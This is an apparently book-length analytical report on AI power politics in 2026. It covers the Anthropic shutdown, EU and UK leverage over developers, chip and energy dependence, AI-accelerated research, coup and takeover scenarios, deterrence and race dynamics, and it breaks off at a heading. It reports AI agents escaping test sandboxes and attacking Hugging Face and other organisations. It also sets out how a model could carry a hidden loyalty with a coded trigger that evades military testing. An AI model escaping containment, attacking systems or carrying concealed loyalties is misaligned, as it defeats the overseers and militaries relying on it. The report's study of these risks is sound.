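States without a frontier developer can fine foreign developers, inspect their models and keep them out of the local market. A few also supply things that developers cannot easily replace, such as chipmaking machines. But none of these states could have restored access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and most of their powers take effect far more slowly than a US government order.

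### What foreign customers lost in June

After Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the British member of parliament Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). The immediate loss was smaller than his complaint suggests, because customers had had Fable for only three days and it returned within three weeks. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working, according to *Who pulls the plug?* (2026), a guide for affected companies by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

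The precedent alarmed foreign politicians more than the loss itself did. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford told Nolan that Europeans had always known about their dependence on American technology but had "never really felt" it.

In February 2025, the Trump administration threatened to turn off Ukraine's Starlink service unless it signed a minerals deal, according to Chatham House, a London think tank. In a March 2026 poll, 86% of Europeans thought the United States might suddenly restrict their access to important technology. Many businesses had still made no plans for this. Marc Warner, head of the British AI company Faculty, said that almost nobody had taken the possibility seriously (Birchall, 2026, *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever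 going to be’*). Anthropic reportedly had more than 300,000 business customers by then, and its revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa had grown more than ninefold in a year.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, responded mildly. It said it was assessing the consequences and that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, urged the EU to quickly adopt a package of laws the Commission had already proposed.

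### Europe's power over its own market

On August 2, seven weeks after the cut-off, the Commission gained powers that few governments have. The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the Commission's AI Office can demand documents and, if those leave questions open, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must give them access. The office can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict sales of a model or withdraw it from the European market.

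Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Alphabet, Google's parent company, could face a fine of more than €9 billion. A developer with $40 billion in annual sales could face one of up to $1.2 billion, about as much as OpenAI expected to spend on compute every nine days in 2026. A company could choose to pay a fine of that size rather than comply.

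Exclusion from Europe would hurt a developer more, but the Commission would be depriving Europeans of the same kind of product they had just complained of losing. Developers can also choose to stay away, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld some of its Llama models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. The US government can retaliate too. Chatham House notes that the Trump administration threatened the EU and the UK with higher tariffs unless they relaxed their rules for American technology companies.

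So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with developers as the office's "first tool of choice". On September 1 the Commission announced that it had sent information requests to more than 30 companies (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the enforcement powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). A study that Christoph cites recommends at least 160 by 2030.

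### The first cases and the research exemption

The EU's first serious test concerns accidents during safety and security testing. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the EU's AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their replies.

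The companies have a plausible defence, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a product goes on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, says in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) that the Act is product legislation, built around ideas such as "placing on the market". Such a law is hard to apply to a model that nobody can buy yet.

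The Commission replies that the duty to assess and reduce serious risks covers a model from the start of its main training run until its retirement. The notification rule supports this reading. Developers must notify the Commission once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, which would make little sense if their duties began only at release. One of the OpenAI models was also Sol, its flagship, and if Sol was already on sale in Europe, OpenAI can hardly call it unreleased research.

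A weaker argument relies on an exception to the research exemption. According to *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny*, testing in real-world conditions is not exempt. The agents did reach real companies' systems, but the exception seems to be meant for trials that a developer deliberately runs outside its laboratory.

The Commission also could not fine anyone until August 2026, although the duties had applied since August 2025. Before it gained that power, OpenAI's models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library, and its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to file a required report about the May incident.

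Even a successful case might not prevent the next accident. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out to Soares that a developer can say it has shut down the model and now uses another. He suggests that regulators spell out safeguards, such as no internet access until a developer has fixed its safety problems. If the Commission gets OpenAI or Anthropic to change how it tests models in California, it will have used its control of a market to gain some control over AI development, which a fine alone would not achieve.

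### Britain's testers

The UK government relies on expertise more than law. It founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute tests frontier models, often before release, for dangerous abilities such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons.

At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models, and several later signed separate agreements with Britain's AI Security Institute, though no British law required them to. They cooperate because the institute's staff know things that a company may not, including secret information about weapons and cyberattacks, and because customers are more likely to believe an outside tester. A developer that disliked the results could give the institute less time with its next model or none at all.

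The institute's findings influence governments that have more legal power. An EU action plan on AI and cybersecurity, published by the Council of the EU, cites the institute's research for its claim that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete without help has been doubling over months rather than years. The plan also says that developers mostly build frontier capabilities outside the EU.

The US government could also end the institute's access. Lutnick's June order covered all foreign nationals, including British government testers, and the secret US testing framework may limit what developers can share with foreign governments. Google DeepMind is based in London, which gives Britain some legal power over its staff, but Google has owned the company since 2014 and decides where its models run.

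The EU is trying to build its own expertise. In the spring Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The European Commission has since promised to help set up a European centre for evaluating models and to work with ENISA on clear conditions for access to them. Euronews (2026) reports that critics dismissed the plan as more paperwork. The AI Office can now demand access by law, which Britain's institute could not do when it started, but it needs skilled testers to use that access.

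### Machines, chips, electricity and money

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Dubach (2026), in *Krugman, Fable 5, and Europe in Decline?*, contrasts this monopoly with Europe's dependence on the United States. In theory, the Netherlands could respond to a cut-off of AI models by stopping exports of the machines.

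But the threat would work slowly. TSMC would keep making chips in Taiwan with the machines it already had, and American developers might not notice a shortage for years. ASML could bring on a shortage sooner by withholding spare parts and repairs, but that would anger its largest customers and leave Europe with fewer chips. Washington also has legal power over ASML, because the machines contain American parts. ASML's most advanced machines have been under US-led export restrictions since 2019, so the monopoly has so far given Washington more power over China than it has given Europe over Washington. That power may not last, because China's state-funded attempt to build its own version of the machines has made significant progress, according to a December 2025 Reuters report cited by Chatham House.

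Taiwan makes most of the world's AI processors, and South Korea makes most of the fast memory they need. A halt to either would have effects within months. But Taiwan counts on American help against China, and South Korea counts on American troops against North Korea, so neither is likely to threaten to cut off American customers. Their factories are more useful as a reason for Washington to defend them. The United States has also drawn South Korea, Japan, the UK, Israel and India into Pax Silica, an alliance for secure chip supplies, which Nolan describes as an attempt to lock allies into an American-led system.

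The Gulf states have cheap energy and plentiful capital, and funds from Abu Dhabi and Qatar have invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. AI companies can replace the capital more easily than the energy, and Anthropic needs Gulf investors less now that it is listed on the stock market. Energy gives the Gulf more influence because a developer short of electricity at home may have to build abroad. But the host still needs American licenses for the chips, and Iranian drone attacks on Gulf states have made the region a riskier place to put them.

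### What a European alternative would cost

On June 3, nine days before the order against Anthropic, the Commission proposed the European Technological Sovereignty Package. Its target is €422 billion ($490 billion) of investment over ten years in chips, data centres, cloud computing, AI and open-source software, but the Commission has not confirmed who would pay. The target averages $49 billion a year across all these areas, about what OpenAI alone expected to spend on compute in 2026.

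One of the proposed laws would triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. The comparison is imperfect, because data centres also do work other than AI and new chips do more with the same electricity. Still, Europe could easily meet its target and end up with a smaller share of the world's AI compute than it has now.

The European Commission also wants developers to use its AI Factories, which are publicly funded computing centres, and its future Gigafactories. Each Gigafactory is planned to have about 100,000 advanced chips, a small fraction of the number OpenAI already uses.

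Public contracts could give European suppliers steadier income, but under the proposed rules only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and accused the Commission of weakening it under American pressure.

Europe's best-known AI developer is the French company Mistral, whose models still trail the American ones. In June it was reportedly trying to raise $3.5 billion at a valuation of $23.2 billion, about a sixtieth of the valuation Anthropic sought when it listed. ASML has invested €1.3 billion in Mistral and cited European autonomy as a reason.

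Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the EU to pool compute with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK. According to figures Nolan cites, the United States and China control about 90% of AI computing infrastructure. If every other country joined the pool, it would have had about 10%, or roughly 1.6 million H100-equivalents, at the end of 2025. That is slightly less than OpenAI alone was using, and American cloud companies own some of that compute.

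Europeans also disagree about whether to try to build frontier AI. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) calls for frontier research in Europe and enough compute to support it. In a European Parliament debate about Mythos, the Dutch member Bart Groothuis said Europe had "a few months at most" to build its own systems, while the Czech member Jaroslava Pokorná Jermanová preferred to spend the money on protecting infrastructure, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*. Wachter would rather see smaller models that need less electricity. If they are only a few percentage points worse, she doubts the gap is worth closing.

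### Open-weight models and the sovereignty premium

A state without a leading AI company can download an open-weight model for much less than it would cost to train one. Developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*), so no foreign government could switch off a ministry's copy. The ministry would still need chips, but if new ones were banned, it could keep using those already in its data centre.

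The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the frontier. Zhipu's newest model matched Mythos Preview at building cyberattacks, but at least five months later. A five-month lag hardly matters for summarising patient records, but a bank that has to find the flaws in its software before attackers do may need the newest model. A European ministry that replaced Claude with a Chinese model would depend on Beijing for later versions, as many American companies already do.

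Chatham House uses the term "sovereignty premium" for the extra cost, or lower quality, that a buyer accepts to get technology from a politically reliable supplier. Suppose a hospital group uses an American model and could keep an open-weight one ready on European servers for an extra €1 million a year. If it expects a 5% chance each year of losing access to the American model, the backup is worth buying when that loss would cost more than €20 million. For most businesses, this calculation has favoured American suppliers. In a survey by CUDO Compute, which sells cloud computing, 43% of organisations said cost and performance outweighed sovereignty. The hospital's calculation leaves out harm to others, so governments have a reason to pay part of the premium.

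### Could the AI market have many centres?

Chatham House thinks more countries will pay the premium, and that this could break up the American and Chinese hold on the market. Its main example is the European satellite company Eutelsat, which had struggled to compete with Starlink's far more developed network. Eutelsat's orders and share price rose after European governments began to fear that Washington might use Starlink against them. Greenland signed a contract with Eutelsat in October 2025, and Taiwan, which wants a backup in case of invasion, has also turned to the company.

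Chatham House points to three other trends. Higher military spending gives smaller countries' AI companies customers. Companies are also working more closely with their home governments, which makes foreign buyers trust them less. Finally, investors may lose patience with the cost of frontier models, and a fall in share prices could shift attention to cheaper open ones. The think tank expects smaller countries to do better at spreading AI through their economies and finding new uses for it than at building the best model.

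Ukraine is the best evidence that states without leading AI companies can still have power. It has no frontier developer, but years of war have made it so good at using drones and AI that Gulf states and the US military called in its experts to help defend against Iranian drones. However, American investment in defence technology is still about three times that of all the European members of NATO combined.

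Segal doubts that this will be enough. He argues that if models keep requiring enormous amounts of energy, compute and capital, and if AI begins to speed up its own development, countries that are behind will never catch up. Europe produced three notable models in 2024, compared with forty in the United States and fifteen in China.

The two forecasts rest on different assumptions about progress. Chatham House looks only about a year ahead, assumes fairly stable progress, leaves out human-level AI and calls its conclusions speculative. Segal's warning is about the future that Chatham House sets aside. The satellite example also fits slow progress better, because a second-best connection still carries a message, but a second-best model may miss the flaw that an attacker's model finds. Chatham House is probably right about everyday office software and many military uses, but the costs so far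 support Segal at the frontier.

### Who depends on whom in a national AI deal

Some governments would rather host American AI than compete with it. In May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, which offers to help governments build data centres in their countries and to adapt ChatGPT to local needs. In return, OpenAI expects partner countries to invest in Stargate, the American data centre plan. The first partner was the United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI and several other companies planned a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, equal to more than half the power capacity of all the data centres OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

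Before a data center is built, the company has the advantage because it can choose another country. In 2026, OpenAI reportedly paused its plans for a Stargate site in Britain, citing high energy costs and uncertain regulation. Once the data center is built, the host state can raise taxes, change the rules or cut the power. The economist Raymond Vernon called this shift in bargaining power the "obsolescing bargain" when he studied mining and oil companies, which cannot move a mine or a well to another country.

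A data centre differs from a mine because its chips need replacing every few years. Each replacement requires the company's money and an American export licence, so the host government has to bargain again. The company also keeps the model's weights and can withhold new versions. A government that seized the building would get machines that soon became outdated, and perhaps no model to run on them. It could run an open-weight model instead, so it has good reason to have one ready before it signs a deal.

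The US government is seeking more such deals through an executive order of July 2025. Groups of American companies can propose packages of chips, data centres, models and software for foreign buyers, and the government helps with financing and diplomacy. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the programme could approve deals the companies would have made anyway. A wealthy Gulf state, for example, has little need for American financing to buy American chips. The programme would add more to US influence in a country that would otherwise build its public services on a free Chinese model.

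Lutnick's order made these packages harder to sell. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that if the United States acted alone, it might gain leverage for a time but encourage allies to reduce their dependence later. A careful buyer could now ask for the right to run the model's weights on its own computers if the US government cut off the service. If the developer agreed, it would risk theft of the weights and might need a US export license to hand them over.

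## Could a company use advanced AI to overpower a state?

No company could overpower a major state with the AI that existed in late 2026. The argument that one might do so within a few years has five premises:

1. AI speeds up AI research.
2. One developer's lead over its rivals widens as a result.
3. The developer keeps its strongest system inside the company.
4. That system gives the developer enough cyber, economic or military power to defeat a state.
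5. The state notices too late to stop it.

The conclusion is less certain than any single premise. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones above it, the chance that all five are true would be only about one in three. Recent evidence supports the premises that AI is speeding up AI research and that developers have stronger models than the ones they sell. The evidence for the other premises is much weaker.

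### AI research done by AI

The best evidence of a speed-up comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week study of Anthropic by a small METR team between August and October. The team reviewed computing and staffing figures and performance data for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training compute could not explain the change, and the team tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of it.

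The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the test results. Outsiders also cannot check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The speed-up is clearest in work that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Models do worse when a task requires judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A company still needs its human researchers if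 its AI writes excellent code but chooses poor experiments.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks that public tests greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He compared projections from METR's tests with data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. The tasks that models were projected to complete 80% of the time were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as those Google observed. By the OpenAI ratio, a model projected to complete 33-hour tasks would complete real research tasks of about one hour. His comparison weakens forecasts that extend METR's trend into next year, but it does not refute the finding that Anthropic's progress has sped up.

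Even if AI greatly speeds up research, progress does not necessarily keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three steps: better models do more research work, more work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. If an improvement worth 10 points on some scale lets AI add 8 points in the next round, and the ratio stays the same, later rounds add 6.4 points, 5.1 points and so on, and the total never passes 50. If the first 10 points instead lead to 12, each round is larger than the one before, and progress accelerates until something else limits it.

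Davidson takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence for a runaway of this kind, which he calls "far from inevitable". A shortage of compute for experiments could still hold researchers back. Even without a runaway, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project are less cautious. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. By this they mean roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model put the chance of a speed-up as large as the one they now infer from METR's report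 below 4%. An error that large is reason to take fast progress seriously but to distrust precise dates.

### Would one developer pull away?

METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which it expects a model to succeed half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR on November 20 that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

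On that trend, a rival six months behind is 6 ÷ 3.6, or about 1.7, doublings behind. Its time horizon is roughly a third of the leader's (2^1.7 is about 3.2), or 8.5 hours when the leader's is 27. If both stay on the trend, that ratio doesn't change.

The lead widens only if the leader speeds up more than its rivals. If the leader moves at twice the old pace for a year while the rival does not speed up, its lead grows from six months to 18, and the rival has about one thirty-second of the leader's time horizon. But OpenAI and Google have capable models of their own to help with research, so there is little reason to expect only one company to speed up.

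Public evidence is thin, but it suggests that the gaps between developers are months rather than years. When Anthropic tested its competitors' models in June, several found the same software flaws as Fable 5. Zhipu's open-weight model matched Mythos Preview at building cyberattacks after a lag of at least five months. Lorica notes that METR's estimate of the acceleration falls from about 2 to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Part of Anthropic's speed may therefore have come from catching up with competitors, which would not give it a widening lead.

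A state that fell behind in AI research could still catch up by stealing. Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps its weights too.

### Why a longer time horizon does not defeat a state

Having three times a rival's time horizon does not give a company three times the power. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the measure shows how difficult a task a model can do, not how long it can work on its own. A 27-hour task is one that might take a newly hired contractor 27 hours. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and automatic scoring. AI does worse on messier work, and overthrowing a government would be far messier than these tasks.

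A model also fails half the time on tasks as long as its time horizon. If a plan had ten steps, each with an independent 50% chance of success, it would work about once in a thousand attempts. An attacker could retry some steps, but a failed break-in at an army's command centre would warn the defenders.

The ratio between two time horizons is also an unreliable guide to the difference in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for a model than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time barely changes after allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. However, the horizons themselves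 could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would turn 27 hours into 12 or 62.

More importantly, a state does not need a model as good as the company's best. It can buy the second-best model from a competitor, and it already has soldiers, police and legal control over the buildings where the best model runs.

### Unreleased models and late warnings

Companies have stronger models than the public can use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing steady progress apart from one jump at Mythos, but that steady progress no longer fits the data when unreleased models are included. He also quotes the analyst Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies can give their own AIs vastly more compute than outside customers use. A company could therefore gain an advantage over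 its customers even while selling them the same model.

A company that keeps a model private loses sales, and a developer that must pay for tens of billions of dollars' worth of compute cannot forgo that revenue for long. But a short delay might be enough. If progress is twice as fast as it used to be, holding a model back for six months gives the company a lead equal to a year of progress at the old pace.

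Whether officials would notice in time depends largely on what companies tell them. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

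The difference between 1.97 and 2 hardly matters in itself, but Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's models of July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The review came out almost four months after that date, which is a long time to wait for a warning when progress is moving at twice the old pace.

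The federal testing framework may not give officials an earlier warning. It is voluntary and built around a model's release, so a developer that never planned to release a model might have no reason to submit it. A supplier or competitor may notice a problem before an agency does. In June, for example, officials learned about Fable's jailbreak from Amazon. Congress could learn more by subpoenaing Anthropic and reading the redacted evidence, a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Mowshowitz endorses.

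Anthropic has been open about its progress. Amodei warned in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and he called for the industry to slow down. Anthropic also let METR see private data and publish a verdict on it. A company planning to surprise its government with a takeover would presumably do neither, so Anthropic's openness is little evidence of how quickly officials would detect a company that hid its progress.

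### From a better model to real power

Segal warns that developers who achieved superintelligence could launch cyberattacks, wield political influence or design exotic weapons to seize power. Each would be dangerous, but a company would struggle to turn any of them into lasting control of a country.

A cyberattack could shut down power stations or steal military secrets, but it would not by itself give the company the people or machines to hold the country. The government could send soldiers to the company's offices even while its own computers were down. A very rich company could buy newspapers and pay for election campaigns, but its money sits in banks that obey the government. A company that designed a new weapon would still need materials, factories and time to test it. A state with nuclear weapons could also threaten to retaliate, unless the company had found a way to disable them.

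Better AI might remove some of these obstacles. For example, a company with millions of capable robots would not need human soldiers. But building the robots would take large factories, which officials could see. Taking over existing forces would be faster, and the AI inside government systems might make that possible.

### AI-enabled coups

Anyone who wants to seize a government illegally needs help. Soldiers must follow the plotters' orders, officials must keep working, and other people who know about the plot must stay quiet. Many coups fail because too few people cooperate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, do without this cooperation. They describe three methods, and the heads of companies and heads of state could use all of them:

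| Method | How a company head could use it | How a head of state could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal AI staff | Replace employees who might object with AI that obeys one person | Replace soldiers, police and officials with AI that obeys one person |
| Hidden loyalties | Sell the army a model that secretly serves the company head | Have a developer build a secret loyalty into military or government AI |
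| Exclusive access | Use an unreleased model for hacking, strategy and persuasion | Reserve the strongest model for loyal officials and deny it to opponents |

A company head could give a model a hidden loyalty by training it to behave normally until it receives a coded message. An army that tested the model without knowing the code could find nothing wrong and install it in thousands of drones. Months later, the company head could send the message, and the drones would stop obeying their commanders. If the company also uses the model to train its successors, the loyalty could pass to them without anyone adding it again.

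The Pentagon's tests of each new version might not catch such covert sabotage. When a company openly refuses a use, as with Anthropic's ban on autonomous killing, the customer at least knows what the model will not do.

Some of these methods would be easier for a head of state to use than for a company head. A president already commands an army and can classify a programme as secret, whereas a company head would first have to get AI into the army's weapons and keep control of it there. In 2026 the US government also gained a say in who receives a strong model first, under a framework it has not published. That is far from exclusive access, but a president could use it as a first step towards exclusive access. A company head and a president working together would be more dangerous than either alone, because the company head could supply the AI and the president could supply the army.

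Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, let auditors look for hidden loyalties, and share access to their strongest systems among several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, which would make it harder for one hidden loyalty to spread through a whole army. An audit helps only if the auditors can see the unreleased models and how the company trained them. METR's access to Anthropic's private data is an early example, but METR depended on the company's consent and had to accept its redactions.

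### What a government could do to stop a company

A frontier model needs large data centres that cannot move. Police can enter them, and a government can order the power company to cut off their electricity. If the AI company hid a copy of the weights abroad, it would still need many thousands of chips to run the model at full strength. Police can stop a violent crime in progress without settling who owns the building, so a government could act before winning a lawsuit or paying for the company.

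Companies that rent their compute, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, are especially vulnerable, because no cloud company would want to help with a coup. Google and SpaceX own their data centres, so no cloud provider could cut them off, but they still depend on electricity, outside chip factories and many employees.

Those employees can refuse to help, warn the police or damage the system. Employees of AI companies already disagree publicly with powerful institutions, as when some from OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court against the Pentagon. This defence weakens as AI takes over more of their work, because an engineer whom the company has replaced can't refuse to run a program. For now, the models' poor judgment in research helps protect against a takeover, because companies still need many people who might object.

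All these defences work best before a company becomes dangerous. If a model had already copied itself into hospitals, power stations and army bases, the government might not dare to switch everything off. Dependence can also develop through legal use. The Pentagon, for example, allowed about six months for removing Claude from its systems.

The defences also belong mainly to the United States, where most frontier developers are based. A small country that ran its hospitals and police on a foreign model could not raid the developer's data centres. If the company attacked it, the country would need help from the company's home government, which might not believe the accusation or might be involved in the attack. A company could therefore overpower a weak foreign state long before it could overpower its home state.

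### Sabotage by rival states

Other countries would also have reasons to intervene. If China believed that an American company was about to build superintelligence, it would care little whether the company or the US government controlled the result. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that this fear could create a new form of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The name comes from the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, in which neither side dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could destroy it in return.

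Deterrence would start with each state watching its rivals' AI projects. If one seemed close to giving its owner control over everyone else, a rival state would sabotage it, perhaps with a cyberattack that spoils a training run. If that failed, the state could bomb the data centre. Because each side knows that its own projects are vulnerable, each has a reason not to try for a monopoly. "Superintelligence Strategy" insists that it is describing incentives states already have, not calling for attacks.

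Critics, including researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. A nuclear launch is easy to recognise, but nobody has defined the point at which an AI project becomes intolerable. METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's private data and still could not say with much confidence whether research was moving 1.3 or 3 times as fast as before. A foreign spy would usually know less, so a state might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

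Sabotage would also do less lasting damage than a nuclear strike. A developer can restart a spoiled training run from a saved copy, and improvements from better algorithms don't require a new building that is easy to spot. A missile strike on American soil would do more harm to the project, but it could start the war that deterrence was supposed to prevent. Fear of sabotage might also lead developers to hide their progress, making it harder for every government to tell when to act.

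For a company, though, the threat is serious even if the theory is wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI have no air defences, so if a hostile state threatened their data centres, they would have to ask the US government for protection. The government could demand a great deal of control in return.

### When nobody controls the system

The argument for a company takeover assumes that the company controls its AI, which it might not. Lifland and colleagues write that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, that is, to ensure it pursues the goals its developers intend. If such a system improved itself while pursuing other goals, the company would have no more power over the result than the state.

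Current models are much less dangerous than that, but developers already have trouble containing them, as OpenAI did in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which METR later investigated.

An attempted coup would make losing control of the AI more likely. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that people who tried to seize power with AI would have to trust it with that power, and could not easily use other people to keep it in check. If the AI had goals of its own, the plotters would have removed the people who might have stopped it.

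The same weakness in testing would also threaten the plotters. If auditors cannot reliably detect a hidden loyalty in a model, a company head cannot be sure that a seemingly loyal model is loyal. It might have picked up an unintended goal in training, or an employee or foreign spy might have made it loyal to someone else. A careful plotter would wait for better tests, but those tests would also help the government find the plot. A reckless plotter, or one who feared that a rival was about to act first, might go ahead anyway.

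## How does rivalry among companies and states affect international agreements on AI?

Rivalry makes agreements on AI more valuable, because a developer that fears losing has a reason to take fewer precautions, but rivalry also gives every signatory a reason to cheat. By December 2026 governments and companies had made many promises about advanced AI, but no international treaty required a frontier developer to slow down or let inspectors in.

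### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to describe a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety is 0.8, its AI has an 80% chance of succeeding and a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

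A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it puts on a rival's success depends on the hostility between the teams, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, while at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If two teams each have a maximum capability of 1 and an enmity of 1, neither knows either team's actual capability, and both take full precautions, each has a 50% chance of winning safely. If one team then cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to about 60%. Nine in ten of those wins are safe, so its chance of winning safely rises to about 54%. The other team's chance falls to about 40%, which gives it a reason to cut its own safety.

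Teams stop cutting safety when a little more speed is no longer worth the added risk. Suppose a team at safety *s* cuts it by a tiny amount *d*. With *n* teams, an enmity of *e* and a maximum capability of *M*, its chance of winning rises by *d/M*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s × e*, so it gains *(d/M) × s × e*. But the team would have won one race in *n* anyway, and the added risk in those races reduces its expected payoff by *d/n*. The gain equals the loss when *s = M/(e × n)*. In the example, that is 1/(1 × 2), or 0.5. Each team then succeeds 25% of the time, and half of all races end in disaster.

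More teams and more hostility both make the outcome worse. With a maximum capability of 1, the chance of disaster is:

| Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| 1 | 50% | 80% |

If skill matters more, teams gain less by skimping on precautions. Doubling the maximum capability from 1 to 2 is enough to make two hostile teams take full precautions.

The model's most surprising result is that the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two hostile teams in the example can see each other's capability. The stronger team then takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, and the lead averages a third when capabilities are random numbers from 0 to 1. More teams generally raise the risk, but they can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win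 against many others.

AI developers release new systems every few months rather than running a single race with one winner. Some precautions also help them sell, since a bank will not buy a system that leaks its customers' data. The race model fits best where a precaution slows the developer down and customers would not notice its absence, as with tests of a system that only the developer's own staff use.

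### When a state can restrain only its own company

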